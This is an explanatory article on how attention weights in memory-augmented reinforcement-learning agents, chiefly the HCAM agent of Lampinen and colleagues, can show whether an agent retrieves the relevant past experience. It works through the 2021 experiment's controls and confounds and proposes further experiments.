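# Using attention weights to test whether reinforcement-learning agents retrieve the relevant past experience

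## How does an agent read from an external memory, and what is an attention weight?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Some agents store their past experience and read from it while they act. They usually do this by attention, which gives every stored item an attention weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and an item with a larger weight contributes more to the result. A researcher can save the weights at every step and see which parts of the past had the largest weights when the agent acted.

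In *Towards mental time travel*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested whether an agent attended more to one early experience when a later instruction made that experience relevant. The agent used a Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM), which first scores summaries of stretches of the past and then reads in detail within the stretches whose summaries scored highest.

### Why an agent needs memory

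A world is partially observable when the agent's current observation leaves out something that matters for its choice. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, formally define this to mean that the current observation and action do not predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. In the game Battleship, their example, an agent that learns only whether its last shot hit has to remember where it has already fired. If it also sees a grid with all its earlier hits and misses, it no longer needs memory, even though the ships are still hidden.

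In the word-learning tasks of *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020), the agent starts in a simulated 3D room with, typically, three everyday objects. As the agent looks at each object, the environment names it with a sentence such as "This is a dax". The agent and the objects then move to new random positions, and the agent receives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". Lifting the right object earns a reward of 1, and lifting a wrong one ends the episode.

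The environment reassigns the nonsense names in every episode. A dax may be a football in one episode and a teddy bear in the next, so remembering earlier episodes doesn't help. The view of the room when the instruction arrives doesn't help either, so an agent without memory can only guess, and will be right one time in three. Lampinen and colleagues made this harder by adding unrelated tasks between the naming and the test, in episodes that lasted up to 450 seconds.

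### Where the dax could be kept

An agent's network has trained parameters, also called weights, which are different from the attention weights that the agent computes anew at each step. The parameters hold what many episodes have in common, such as how to walk up to an object or what "pick up" means. Ramani (2019) points out in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* that they change too slowly to store single experiences. They are therefore poorly suited to storing what the agent learns about the dax.

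Many agents also have a recurrent state. This is a list of numbers of fixed length, which the network rewrites at every step from the previous state and the new observation:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Anything the agent remembers must fit into h and survive every update. If a hundred steps pass between the naming and the instruction, the information about the dax goes through a hundred updates, each of which mixes in something new. It may well survive, but there may be no separate part of h that a researcher could identify as the memory of the dax.

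An external memory is a store of past activations (numbers the network computed earlier), kept separate from the network's parameters. The simplest kind is a table that grows. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes a comparison agent that writes one vector into an empty row at each time step. HCAM instead stores chunks, which are fixed-length runs of consecutive steps (16 steps in the word-learning tasks). In both designs, the dax episode has its own place in memory, and that place gets its own attention weight. The analysis depends on having these separate weights, and a recurrent state has no equivalent.

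An agent may have an external memory without being able to use it. After a billion training steps on the three-object task, Hill and colleagues' agent with only a recurrent network (an LSTM) picked the right object 33% of the time, which is chance, and so did their agent with an external memory. The agent with external memory reached 98% only once they added a second training objective, which made it reconstruct the current image and words from its internal code. Without that objective, the memory's rows presumably did not contain enough information to be useful.

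### One read, step by step

A computer normally fetches data by address. In *content-based addressing*, which *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes for neural networks, the network produces an approximation of part of what it needs and finds the rest by comparing that approximation with the stored contents for resemblance. The now standard vocabulary for this comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer.

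To read from memory, the agent first computes a query, a vector based on its current situation, including the instruction. Every stored item has a key, a vector to compare with the query, and a value, the vector that the read can return. Hill and colleagues built keys from language and values from vision. The query from "Pick up a dax" can therefore match the key from "This is a dax", and the read returns what the agent saw at that moment, which is what it now has to look for. In other designs, the same stored vector serves as both key and value.

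The agent then computes a similarity score for each item. Vaswani and colleagues take the dot product of the query and key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and divide it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, because longer vectors otherwise produce very large scores. Wayne and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, multiplied by a sharpness factor that the agent sets at each step.

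The softmax function turns scores into attention weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that item i gets

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. Finally, the agent multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. This weighted sum is the output of the read, and the rest of the network uses it along with everything else it computes.

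In this example with made-up scores, an agent's memory holds four items: a football seen with the words "This is a dax", a cushion seen with "This is a blicket", a vase seen with a third nonsense word, and a bare wall seen with no words. For the instruction "Pick up a dax", the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 26.52. The football's weight is 20.09 / 26.52, or 0.76. If the instruction changes to "Pick up a blicket", the scores become 0, 3, 1 and 0.

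| Stored item | Score for "dax" | Weight | Score for "blicket" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, "This is a dax" | 3 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Cushion, "This is a blicket" | 1 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Vase, third word | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Bare wall, no words | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The store is the same for both columns of weights, and only the query differs. Suppose each value is a list of three numbers, which stand for "football", "cushion" and "vase". The football's value is (1, 0, 0), the cushion's is (0, 1, 0), the vase's is (0, 0, 1) and the wall's is (0, 0, 0). The first read then returns (0.76, 0.10, 0.10), which is mostly football, and the second returns (0.04, 0.81, 0.11), which is mostly cushion.

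The size of a single weight depends on more than how well that item matches the query. Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one item's score lowers the weights of the others. If the cushion's score for "dax" rose from 1 to 3, the football's weight would fall from 0.76 to 0.46, even though its own score had not changed. The weights also depend on how far apart the scores are. Doubling all four "dax" scores keeps the items in the same order but raises the football's weight from 0.76 to 0.96. The number of items matters too, since a weight of 0.10 is small among four items but very large among four hundred. Lampinen and colleagues therefore plot relative attention, which is an item's weight divided by the average weight over all stored items.

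### Layers and heads

The description so far has covered one query and one set of weights, but real agents compute many of both at every step. A transformer is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below, and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head learns its own way of forming queries, keys and values, so one head can match on words while another matches on location. Vaswani and colleagues argue that a single head would average such different matches together.

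The memory in Lampinen and colleagues' agent has four layers with eight heads each. Each layer first attends directly to recent time steps (the local attention window) and then reads from the external memory. Local attention alone produces 4 × 8 = 32 sets of attention weights at every time step, and the memory reads add more. Each layer also stores its own inputs, so the memory holds four versions of the naming of the dax. MERLIN, the main agent of Wayne and colleagues, has three read heads in the part that predicts observations and one in the part that chooses actions, so it produces only four sets per step.

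The question "How much did the agent attend to the dax?" therefore has no single answer. The analyst has to choose a layer, a head and a moment, or average across them, and averages can mislead. If one head out of eight gives the football a weight of 0.90 and the other seven give it 0.01 each, the mean is about 0.12. The mean would also be 0.12 if all eight heads gave it that weight, even though no head would then single out the football.

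### The hypothesis, and why success does not settle it

The hypothesis is that the agent gives more weight to an experience when it needs it. In the example, the weight on the football's row should be high after "Pick up a dax" and lower after "Pick up a blicket". In this query-dependent reading, the weights follow the agent's current need rather than a fixed preference, such as one for whatever it stored first. The architecture allows this pattern but does not force it. The training objectives reward lifting the right object and reconstructing observations, but do not specify which row should get the weight.

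If the agent finds the dax 98 times in 100, it must have kept the information somewhere, but we can't tell where from its success rate alone.

An agent can also carry past information in its recurrent state. Hill and colleagues shrank their agent's external memory to 50 rows, although a well-trained agent's episodes usually lasted 80 to 120 steps, so the oldest rows dropped out before the episode ended. To their surprise, the agent still learned the task efficiently. They concluded that its LSTM must have retained the information that the external memory lost. They inferred this from the agent's performance and did not look inside the LSTM, but it is hard to see where else the information could have been.

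A long delay also does not prove that the agent used an external store. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The agents had to report a one-bit cue from the first step of an episode after a long run of blank observations. With one type of frozen network they succeeded every time at delays of up to 256 steps, and with another at 128. One bit is far less to remember than three pairings of words and objects, so the result does not show that a recurrent state would be enough for the dax. But it does mean that the length of the delay alone is weak evidence about where the information was stored.

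An agent can also use attention to recent steps to look straight back at the naming of the dax. It then has less need to retrieve the naming from the external memory, and it earns the same reward. Shortly before the final version of their 2021 paper was due, Lampinen and colleagues discovered that a configuration error had made the local attention window much longer than they intended. After they fixed it, the HCAM agent generalised somewhat worse on the word-learning tasks, though still much better than the agents they compared it with. They attributed the earlier, higher scores at least partly to the long window.

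Some of a memory agent's advantage may not come from memory. Tao and colleagues compared agents on simulated walking tasks, and more often than not a recurrent agent with part of the state hidden outscored a memoryless agent that could see all of it. Recovering the hidden information cannot explain the higher scores, because the memoryless agent already had it, so something else about the recurrent network or its training must have helped.

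Agents with equal scores can also use the past differently. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested seven memory designs on games that come in two versions, one with the full state on screen and one with part of it hidden. Two of the designs earned almost identical average returns on the hidden versions, 0.469 and 0.471. But the first design's return fell by 0.090 less than the second's when the state went from visible to hidden, which suggests that it was better at reconstructing the hidden information and worse at something unrelated. In the fully visible versions, the current frame contains everything an agent needs, but the trained agents' estimates of future reward still depended substantially on frames from the first two-thirds of the episode.

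## What did the 2021 experiment compare, and what did it find?

Lampinen and colleagues measured an agent's attention to one chunk of its memory at two moments in the same run. The chunk held the agent's first encounter with three new words. At one moment the agent had to find an object named by one of those words, and at the other it had to find an object whose name it had learned later. On average, the agent attended more to the chunk when it needed one of the three words.

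### How HCAM stores the past

Each of the memory's four layers attends to recent steps, then applies an HCAM block, then passes the result through a small feed-forward network. Lampinen and colleagues adapted this design from an earlier transformer agent, replacing its lookback over a fixed stretch of older steps with the HCAM block.

At every time step, each layer saves its input, a vector of 512 numbers. Once it has saved 16 of these vectors, the layer stores them in order as one chunk. It also stores a summary of the chunk, which is the average of the 16 vectors.

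An average is a crude summary because it gives every step equal weight. If the sentence "This is a dax" reaches the agent during 4 of the 16 steps, those steps make up only a quarter of the summary. The rest comes from the other twelve, when the agent might be glancing at the wall or walking to the next object. Lampinen and colleagues call the method "relatively naïve" and suggest that a learned compression might do better.

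Each chunk also ends after 16 steps, whether or not an event has ended. This seems to matter little, at least in another of their tasks, where the agent watches a series of 16-step dances and must later walk to the dancer who performed a given one. The agent also did well there with chunks of 12, 28 and 32 steps, even when the chunks did not line up with the dances.

### How HCAM reads

A read has two stages. The layer first compares the current situation with the summary of every chunk:

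R = softmax(Q(x) · S)

Here x is the current input to the HCAM block, rescaled to a standard range. Q is a learned linear map that turns x into a query, and S is the set of chunk summaries, which serve as keys. The softmax turns the dot products into one weight per chunk, and the weight Rᵢ is the relevance of chunk i.

The layer then keeps only the k chunks with the highest relevance and reads each of them in detail:

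read = Σ Rᵢ · MHA(x, Cᵢ), summed over the top k chunks

Cᵢ is the full sequence of 16 vectors in chunk i, and MHA stands for multi-head attention. Each of the eight attention heads assigns its own weights to the chunk's 16 steps and returns a weighted sum. The layer multiplies each chunk's result by that chunk's relevance, adds up the results, and adds the total to its input, so the retrieved memory supplements the agent's view of the present.

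In the following example with made-up scores, the memory holds four chunks and k is 2. The agent has just received the instruction "Pick up a dax".

| Chunk | Score | Relevance R | Read in detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming of the dax and two other objects | 2 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Naming of three other objects, later | 1 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Walking across the room | 0 | 0.08 | No |
| Facing a wall | 0 | 0.08 | No |

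The read is 0.61 times the detailed result from the first chunk plus 0.22 times the detailed result from the second. As the formula stands, the layer does not rescale the weights of the chunks it keeps, so they add up to 0.83. If one head puts half its weight within the first chunk on the step at which the agent saw the football and heard its name, that step's overall weight is 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.3.

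An HCAM read produces two kinds of attention weight, one for the relevance of a whole chunk and one for single steps inside it. The 2021 analysis examines the relevance of whole chunks. Each layer computes this relevance with one query, so four numbers, one per layer, describe how strongly the agent attended to a given chunk at any time step. Analyzing these weights doesn't require averaging over the eight heads.

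In the word-learning tasks k was 16, so each layer could read up to 16 × 16 = 256 past steps in detail. This reduces computation considerably when the memory is large. With 100 chunks, ordinary attention would compare the query with all 1,600 steps, while HCAM compares it with 100 summaries and then 256 steps. With 25 chunks the reduction is modest, from 400 comparisons to 281, and the first stage leaves out only nine chunks.

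Reading only a few items does not by itself explain the agent's success. Lampinen and colleagues also built an agent without chunks that attended only to the 16 highest-scoring time steps. Neither this agent nor a version with 32 steps learned the word tasks properly.

### What training can and cannot teach the memory

A network learns by using signals called gradients to trace how each parameter contributed to an error, then adjusting it. Lampinen and colleagues stopped gradients from flowing into the memory. When the agent picks the wrong object, training can change how it forms queries and uses what it reads, but gradients from that error cannot pass through the memory to change how the agent encoded the scene during the naming.

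One reason for stopping the gradients is that the agent then has to keep only its past activations, not the computations behind them, so it can store a much longer past. Another is that it reduces the difficulties of choosing the top k chunks, since gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no choice. Gradients can still pass through Rᵢ, because the layer multiplies each chunk's result by it. Training can therefore raise the relevance of a chunk that helped and lower that of one that did not.

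The agent still has to learn what to store in memory. It learned this from an added objective, reconstructing the current image and words, as in the experiments of Hill and colleagues. When Lampinen and colleagues removed that objective, their agent performed below chance on the word tasks.

### The word-learning task with distractors

Each episode of the task has three phases. In the learn phase, the agent approaches three objects and receives a nonsense name for each. In Hill and colleagues' default training, it also receives a reward of 0.1 for every object it visits. Without this reward, it would rarely collect all the names and would have almost nothing to learn from.

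Lampinen and colleagues added the distract phase. It uses three kinds of object (trains, robots and rockets) that never appeared in the learn phase and always kept their ordinary names. The agent is placed in a room with all three and receives an instruction such as "lift the rocket". Lifting the correct object earns a reward of 0.1. If the agent lifts a wrong one, it has to stay until it lifts the correct object or 20 seconds pass. All the agents soon mastered this task, so the distract phase mostly served to put time and unrelated events between the naming and the test.

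In the test phase, the three objects from the learn phase reappear in new positions, and the agent must lift the one named in the instruction.

The agents trained on episodes with zero, one or two distract phases. In episodes with ten, the HCAM agent chose correctly 93.0% of the time, averaged over three training runs. An agent with a TransformerXL memory, which attends to a longer but still limited stretch of recent steps, reached 76.7%. An agent with only an LSTM reached 21.0%, below the one-in-three chance level, because it often ran out of time and unfinished episodes counted as failures.

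### Four episodes in a row

During training, the agent's memory was empty at the start of every episode, so it never held more than one set of new words, and the instruction always concerned a word from that set. For a harder evaluation, Lampinen and colleagues joined several episodes into a super-episode without clearing the memory between them. The attention analysis used super-episodes of four episodes with one distract phase each.

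| Episode | Learn phase | Distract phase | Test phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn 1: three new words | Distract 1 | Test 1: a word from learn 1 |
| 2 | Learn 2: three new words | Distract 2 | Test 2: a word from learn 2 |
| 3 | Learn 3: three new words | Distract 3 | Test 3: a word from learn 3 |
| 4 | Learn 4: three new words | Distract 4 | Test 4: a word from learn 1 |

The first three tests are of a kind the agent saw in training. Test 4 is different, and Lampinen and colleagues call it a "surprise test" on their conference poster. The agent has just learned three words in learn 4, but the instruction concerns a word from learn 1. The agent has been through ten other phases since then, and its training never rewarded it for remembering an old word after new ones were introduced.

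An agent could do perfectly well in training by always turning to the most recent naming, but in test 4 this habit would lead it to the wrong chunk. Lampinen and colleagues took the wrong objects in the room from learn 1, like the dax, so the agent had to know which of the three objects in that group was the dax. If the wrong objects had come from learn 2 or learn 3, the agent could have succeeded with only a vague memory that the word "dax" belonged with a certain group of objects.

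The HCAM agent scored lower on such tests in the published paper than in the first version, which Lampinen and colleagues posted in May 2021. In the first version, the HCAM agent scored 96.0% on the final test after four episodes with one distract phase each, while TransformerXL scored 34.4% and the LSTM 6.1%. Between the two versions, the team corrected the error that had lengthened the local attention window. The published version reports a somewhat easier setting, four episodes without distract phases, in which HCAM scored 82.8%, TransformerXL 49.3% and the LSTM 19.8%. With two episodes and five distract phases in each, the corrected HCAM agent scored 71.1% and the TransformerXL agent 48.7%.

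The attention analysis corresponds to the older scores, because it used the original, harder setting and, according to the paper, most of the supplementary experiments ran with the longer window. The result therefore applies to an agent that did better on test 4 than the corrected agent did.

### Attention to the first chunk in test 3 and test 4

Lampinen and colleagues ran the agent through 100 super-episodes and recorded its attention weights in every phase to see whether it attended to the right part of its external memory in test 4. The agent chose the right object in that test in 93 super-episodes. They analysed only those 93, so the result may not apply when the agent chooses wrongly, as it did in the other seven.

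They then looked at a single item in memory, the first chunk of learn 1. This chunk covers the agent's first 16 steps, because a super-episode starts with learn 1. According to the paper, it generally contained most or all of the learn phase, so it usually held the namings of all three objects. Attention to the chunk can show that the agent attended to learn 1, but not which of the three names it retrieved. That would require the weights on single steps inside the chunk, which the analysis does not report.

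A high weight on this chunk in test 4 would have been hard to interpret on its own, because the agent might always give a high weight to the first thing it stored, whatever the instruction. So Lampinen and colleagues also measured the weight on the same chunk in test 3 of the same super-episode, when the agent was looking for an object from learn 3 and did not need anything from learn 1. They call this a within-episode control. The two tests also differ in other ways, such as how much the agent has stored.

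For both tests, they averaged the weight on the chunk over the phase and expressed it as relative attention, where 1 means the chunk got as much weight as the average chunk in memory. They did this separately for each layer and plotted the averages over the 93 super-episodes with 95% confidence intervals.

Lampinen and colleagues report that relative attention to the first chunk was "significantly higher" in test 4 than in test 3 in all four layers. They show the sizes of the differences only in a plot. The labels on its vertical axis stop at 2, so the averages can hardly have exceeded two or three times the uniform level. If the memory holds 25 chunks, the average weight is 0.04, and a relative attention of 2 means a weight of 0.08. On average, then, the agent shifted some weight towards the relevant chunk but did not put most of its weight there.

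The plotted averages may understate how sharply the agent attends to the chunk when it needs the names. A test phase includes all the steps in which the agent turns around, walks across the room and lifts the object, and it may need its memory of the names in only a few of them. If relative attention to the chunk were 6 for two steps of a test and 1 for the other eighteen, the average would be 1.5. A steady, mild preference for the chunk throughout the test could produce the same average.

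### The pattern across the whole memory

The main result concerns one chunk out of many. To illustrate attention to the rest, Lampinen and colleagues picked two super-episodes at random and plotted the relative attention to every stored chunk in each of the four layers. The plots cover the last four phases (test 3, learn 4, distract 4 and test 4) and average attention within each phase, but not across super-episodes.

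In the higher layers, chunks that had a large weight in one phase clearly lost it in another, as one would expect if the agent was looking for different things. Lampinen and colleagues also note "some consistent biases within each super-episode", especially in the lower layers, meaning that certain chunks kept a high weight whatever the agent was doing.

Some weights in the lowest layer were very large. In the first example, the axis labels, in multiples of the average weight, go up to 15 for that layer, 6 for the layer above it, and only 2 and 4 for the upper two. This super-episode had filled roughly 25 chunks or slightly more by the end, so a chunk with 15 times the average weight would have taken about half of all the weight in its layer. In the second example, the labels for the lowest layer go up to 6 and memory held fewer than 20 chunks, so a single chunk may have taken about a third.

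The paper does not explain why the layers differ. One possible reason is that a higher layer's input already includes what the lower layers read, so its query may reflect the task more fully. The lower layers may also do work that stays the same in every phase, such as tracking where the agent is in the super-episode. Two examples are too few to tell, and Lampinen and colleagues offer them only "to give a flavor" of the full patterns.

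The plots show the weights before the layer selected the top 16 chunks, so some chunks have a visible weight even though the layer did not read them. In the second example this can apply to only a few chunks, because the memory held little more than 16. In the first, the layer would have skipped about a third of the chunks by the end. The appendix does not report how often the first chunk of learn 1 was among the 16 that the agent read in test 4. Its above-average weight would usually have been enough to put it there, but when one or two chunks take most of the weight in a layer, many of the chunks the layer reads have a relative attention well below 1.

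### What Lampinen and colleagues concluded

Lampinen and colleagues write that "selective patterns of memory access" support the agent's ability to recall words across episodes. They conclude that the agent is "distributing its attention intelligently, in a query-dependent way".

The second half of that sentence closely matches the data. The agent gave the same stored chunk different weights in two tests, and the larger weight came in the test that required it. "Intelligently" also implies that the shift in attention helped the agent. That is a reasonable guess, given that the agent found the right object in all 93 super-episodes, but the analysis did not test whether changing the attention weights would make the agent fail.

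They also write that the agent attends "most strongly" to its memories of learn 1 when it has to recall a word from that phase. This is based on comparing one chunk's weight at two moments, so it does not show that the chunk had a larger weight in test 4 than every other chunk in memory. In the lowest layer, it probably often did not. The learn 1 chunk's average weight there was at most two or three times the uniform level, while in both randomly chosen examples some chunk in that layer reached about six times that level or more.

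## What does the within-episode control rule out, and what does it leave open?

The agent's parameters stay the same between test 3 and test 4 because it is no longer training. The first chunk also stays the same, because the agent stored it during learn 1 and never rewrites it. If the chunk's attention weight rises, the cause must be the query or the other chunks.

The formula for relative attention shows this exactly. Dividing the first chunk's softmax weight by the average weight gives

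relative attention = exp(s₁) / average of exp(sⱼ) over all chunks

The first chunk's summary is fixed, so its score, s₁, changes only when the query does. Relative attention rises if the query matches the first chunk better or the other chunks worse.

### Explanations that the control rules out

If the agent always favoured its first chunk, that chunk would get the same share of attention whatever the instruction. Such a preference therefore cannot explain a difference between the tests, apart from a small one caused by the growth of the memory. Training may well have encouraged the preference, because the oldest chunk in every training episode held names that the agent would need.

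The chunk might also stand out because of what happened in that learn phase. For example, the agent may have walked close to a large, bright object, which then dominated the chunk's average vector. Both measurements are of the same chunk, so this would raise its weight in both tests.

Any test might also lead the agent to look for moments when it heard a name. The chunk from learn 1 contains such moments, so it could attract some attention even in test 3. The comparison removes the attention common to both tests and leaves whatever is specific to test 4.

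The control also rules out differences between super-episodes, because Lampinen and colleagues measured tests 3 and 4 in each one. If they had compared test 4 in some super-episodes with test 3 in others, the two groups would have differed in their objects, words, room layouts and length.

Research on language models suggests that fixed preferences can be large. In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) ranked search results by giving a model a list of documents followed by a search query and scoring each document by the attention it received from the query's words. Part of that attention went to punctuation and other meaningless items, so they also scored the same documents with the query "N/A" and subtracted those scores.

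*How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2026) tested the subtraction by shuffling the documents. For one model, the rank correlation between scores before and after shuffling was 0.285 without the subtraction and 0.485 with it, where 1 would mean that document order made no difference. The control query removed some of the effect of position, but much of it remained.

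The softmax is one likely reason. A fixed preference adds to an item's score and therefore multiplies its weight. When the query changes, a favoured item's weight changes more than an ordinary item's, and subtraction does not correct for that. In HCAM, the control shows that the weight on the first chunk changed, but a standing preference for that chunk may also have made the change look bigger.

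A preference for recent memories would shrink the measured difference. Seven phases separate learn 1 from test 3 and ten separate it from test 4, so an agent that favoured recent memories would give learn 1 less weight in test 4. By then the agent would also have newer names, from learn 4, and in training the newest names were always the right ones. If the agent had this preference, the effect of the question was probably larger than the measured difference.

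### What else changed between the tests

By test 4 the agent has been through three more phases (test 3, learn 4 and distract 4). More time has passed, and its memory holds more chunks, which by itself slightly affects relative attention.

Test 4 is also a kind of question that never appeared in training, so the query might match nothing well, which would spread the weight more evenly. If learn 1 had a below-average weight in test 3, this alone could raise its relative attention towards 1, though not above 1. A learned fallback is harder to rule out. When nothing recent matches the word, the agent might attend to its oldest chunk, because that chunk always held the names in training. It would then attend to learn 1 without recognising the word.

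The agent may also have needed its external memory less in test 3 than in test 4. Only distract 3 separates learn 3 from test 3, and the local attention window was probably longer than intended, so the agent may have been able to attend directly to the names it needed. In test 4, the names it needed were ten phases back.

*A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* (Lu et al.) shows that retrieval can depend on what a network's recurrent state already holds. Lu et al. used reinforcement learning to train a network with an LSTM and an external memory to predict the next step in a simulated event, such as a visit to a coffee shop. In some trials the event had two parts, and observations from the first helped predict the second. In one condition the LSTM kept its state between the parts. In another, Lu et al. erased that state, so the network could recover the information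 only from its external memory. The external memory held the same items in both conditions, but the network retrieved them much more strongly after the erasure.

Lu et al.'s network had a gate that controlled the strength of retrieval. HCAM has no such gate, but its query can have a similar effect, because a longer query vector spreads the scores further apart and concentrates the weight on the best matches. If the agent needed its external memory for names in test 4 but not in test 3, weight could move towards every chunk in which it had heard a name. Learn 1 would then receive more weight along with the others, even if the agent was not looking for learn 1 in particular.

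The choice of super-episodes may have slightly raised the average relative attention in test 4. Lampinen and colleagues kept only those in which the agent succeeded in test 4, and they do not mention a matching requirement for test 3. If the agent tends to fail when it attends little to learn 1, dropping the failures raises the average for test 4. The effect must be small, though. Relative attention cannot be negative, so restoring the seven missing super-episodes could lower that average by at most 7%.

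### Competition between chunks

Learn 1 can also gain weight because another chunk loses it. Suppose the memory holds ten chunks in both tests, and learn 1 always scores 1, a mild fixed preference. In test 3, the requested word gives learn 3 a score of 3, and the other eight chunks score 0. The exponentials are 2.72 for learn 1, 20.09 for learn 3 and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 30.81. Learn 1 gets a weight of 0.088, or a relative attention of 0.88.

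In test 4, the agent no longer needs learn 3, and that chunk's score falls to 0. The total is now 11.72, so learn 1 gets a weight of 0.23 and a relative attention of 2.3. Its relative attention has more than doubled, although the query matches learn 1 no better than before.

Reading in this example is still query-dependent, because the weight on learn 3 changes with the requested word. But the agent only lowers its score for learn 3, without raising its score for learn 1. So the control rules out a chunk with a fixed weight, but not quite one with a fixed score.

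Competition alone is unlikely to explain the finding. The other chunks would have to receive more weight in test 3 than in test 4, even though the agent was looking for a name in both tests. The agent also chose correctly in all 93 super-episodes, so it must have found the name somewhere.

However, that may not have been the first chunk. In test 1, the agent heard one of the three words from learn 1 again, saw all three objects, and presumably lifted the right one in most cases. If test 4 asked for the same word, a memory of test 1 could have been enough. Lampinen and colleagues do not report how often the two tests used the same word.

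### The objects in view

The most serious problem is that the objects in the room changed along with the word. In test 3 they came from learn 3, and in test 4 they all came from learn 1. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured only two of the four combinations of word and objects.

| | Objects from learn 3 in the room | Objects from learn 1 in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Word from learn 3 | Test 3 | Not measured |
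| Word from learn 1 | Not measured | Test 4 |

Suppose the football was called a dax in learn 1. Seeing the football again in test 4 may be enough to raise the agent's attention weight on the chunk from learn 1, whatever the instruction is.

HCAM's design allows this because the agent combines what it sees and what it reads before passing them to its memory, and it is trained to preserve both. A chunk's summary can therefore contain traces of both the football and the word "dax", and the query can match either.

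In Hill and colleagues' agent with language keys, the current view could influence the query, but the query could match only stored words. They point out that an agent that has to produce words could do the reverse, matching on vision and returning language. HCAM's design does not determine which kind of matching it does.

An agent that retrieves by name would read "dax", recover what the football looked like, and search the room for it. An agent that retrieves by sight would look at an object, recover the moment when it first saw it, and check whether the name from that moment matches the instruction, moving on to the next object if it doesn't. Both strategies solve test 4 and would raise the weight on learn 1. Both are also query-dependent, since what the agent sees is part of its query. But the word leads the agent to the memory only if the agent retrieves by name.

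Because all the objects came from learn 1, the agent could not succeed with only a vague memory. This made its choice more informative but its attention harder to interpret.

Karypis and colleagues found that the context of a question can strongly affect attention. In the InstructIR benchmark, each search query comes with a long description of the person asking. They kept the description, replaced the query with "N/A", and ranked the documents by how much the description changed the attention each one received. Across three language models, these rankings scored between 0.62 and 0.78 out of 1, while rankings based on a run with neither query nor description scored about 0.05. The description alone was enough to direct attention to relevant documents, and the objects in the room could direct the agent's attention in the same way.

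### What the saved weights could still show

Lampinen and colleagues did not run the analyses and experiments proposed from here on, though some of them have precedents in other work.

The weights they saved would already allow a better comparison. The agent doesn't need learn 2 in either test, so the chunk from that phase can serve as a reference. In a given layer at a given time step, the ratio of the two weights is

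w₁ / w₂ = exp(s₁ − s₂)

The sum in the softmax cancels, so the ratio depends neither on the number of chunks nor on the weight that learn 3 takes. In the ten-chunk example above, the ratio is 2.72 in both tests, so the query's match with learn 1 did not improve relative to its match with learn 2. A higher ratio in test 4 would mean that the query had moved towards learn 1 in particular. It would also count against a general need for names as the explanation, since that should raise both weights, but it would not rule out a fallback to the oldest chunk or an effect of the objects in view.

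The first moments of test 4 could help show whether the agent attends to learn 1 because it sees the objects. The agent starts the test at a random position and presumably sometimes faces away from all three objects. In those cases, it has the instruction but has not seen any of the objects for several phases. If the weight on learn 1 is already high, the sight of the objects cannot be the reason. This analysis would need a record of what the agent saw at each step.

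### Copying the agent before the question

A new experiment could remove several differences at once by copying the agent. Just before test 4, the researcher would save the agent's memory, its local attention window and the state of the room, then start several runs from that copy, each with a different instruction. All the runs would have the same past and the same stored chunks.

One run should ask for a word from learn 1 and another for a word from learn 2, because both words are old and the agent never practised either kind of question. A word from learn 4 would be a worse comparison, since the agent might find it in its local attention window. A further run could use "lift the rocket", whose meaning never changes, to measure attention when the agent needs no new name.

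Chen and colleagues did much the same with language models. Because the query came after the documents, the model could process the documents once and reuse the stored result for both the real query and the "N/A" query. The "N/A" query added only about 30% to the running time.

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) is a partial precedent with agents. A separate network learned to answer varied questions about a simulated 3D world from an agent's internal state, without affecting the agent. This method can show what information the state contains, but not which memory the agent would read if it received a different instruction.

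Experimenters can test a network on every question using the same stored past, but they cannot copy people in this way. Lu et al. modelled their task on a 2016 experiment by a different Chen and colleagues, who compared three groups of viewers. One group watched both halves of a television episode back to back, another waited a day between them, and the third saw only the second half.

The copies would start out identical but soon diverge. One copy looking for a football may turn left where another turns right, and from then on they see different things. The researcher could use only the first few steps, or play the same recorded images to every copy and ignore the actions it chooses.

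### Keeping the objects the same

Copying the agent solves the problem of the visible objects only if the room is the same in every run. One way to do this is to show one object each from learn 1, learn 2 and learn 3. The agent can then find the right object for a word from any of these phases, and differences in attention at the first step must come from the word. However, the agent could choose correctly with only a vague memory of which word belonged to which phase.

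Showing all six objects from learn 1 and learn 2 would keep the choice demanding, but the agent trained with only three. Hill and colleagues tested an agent trained on three objects in episodes with more, and it chose correctly about 70% of the time with five objects and about 50% with eight. The agent would probably make more mistakes with six objects than with three, though these figures are only a rough guide because those episodes also had more names to learn.

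To measure the effect of the objects themselves, the researcher could fill the two empty cells of the table, for example by showing the objects from learn 1 and asking for a word from learn 3. Such a test would have no right answer, but attention at its start would still be informative.

Whether the control run should contain the objects depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Karypis and colleagues found that subtracting the wrong control can give worse results than subtracting none. On InstructIR, one model's rankings scored 0.578 without subtraction. They scored 0.825 with a control that left out both the query and the description, but only 0.275 with a control that kept the description. The description helped identify the relevant documents, so subtracting its effect removed useful information.

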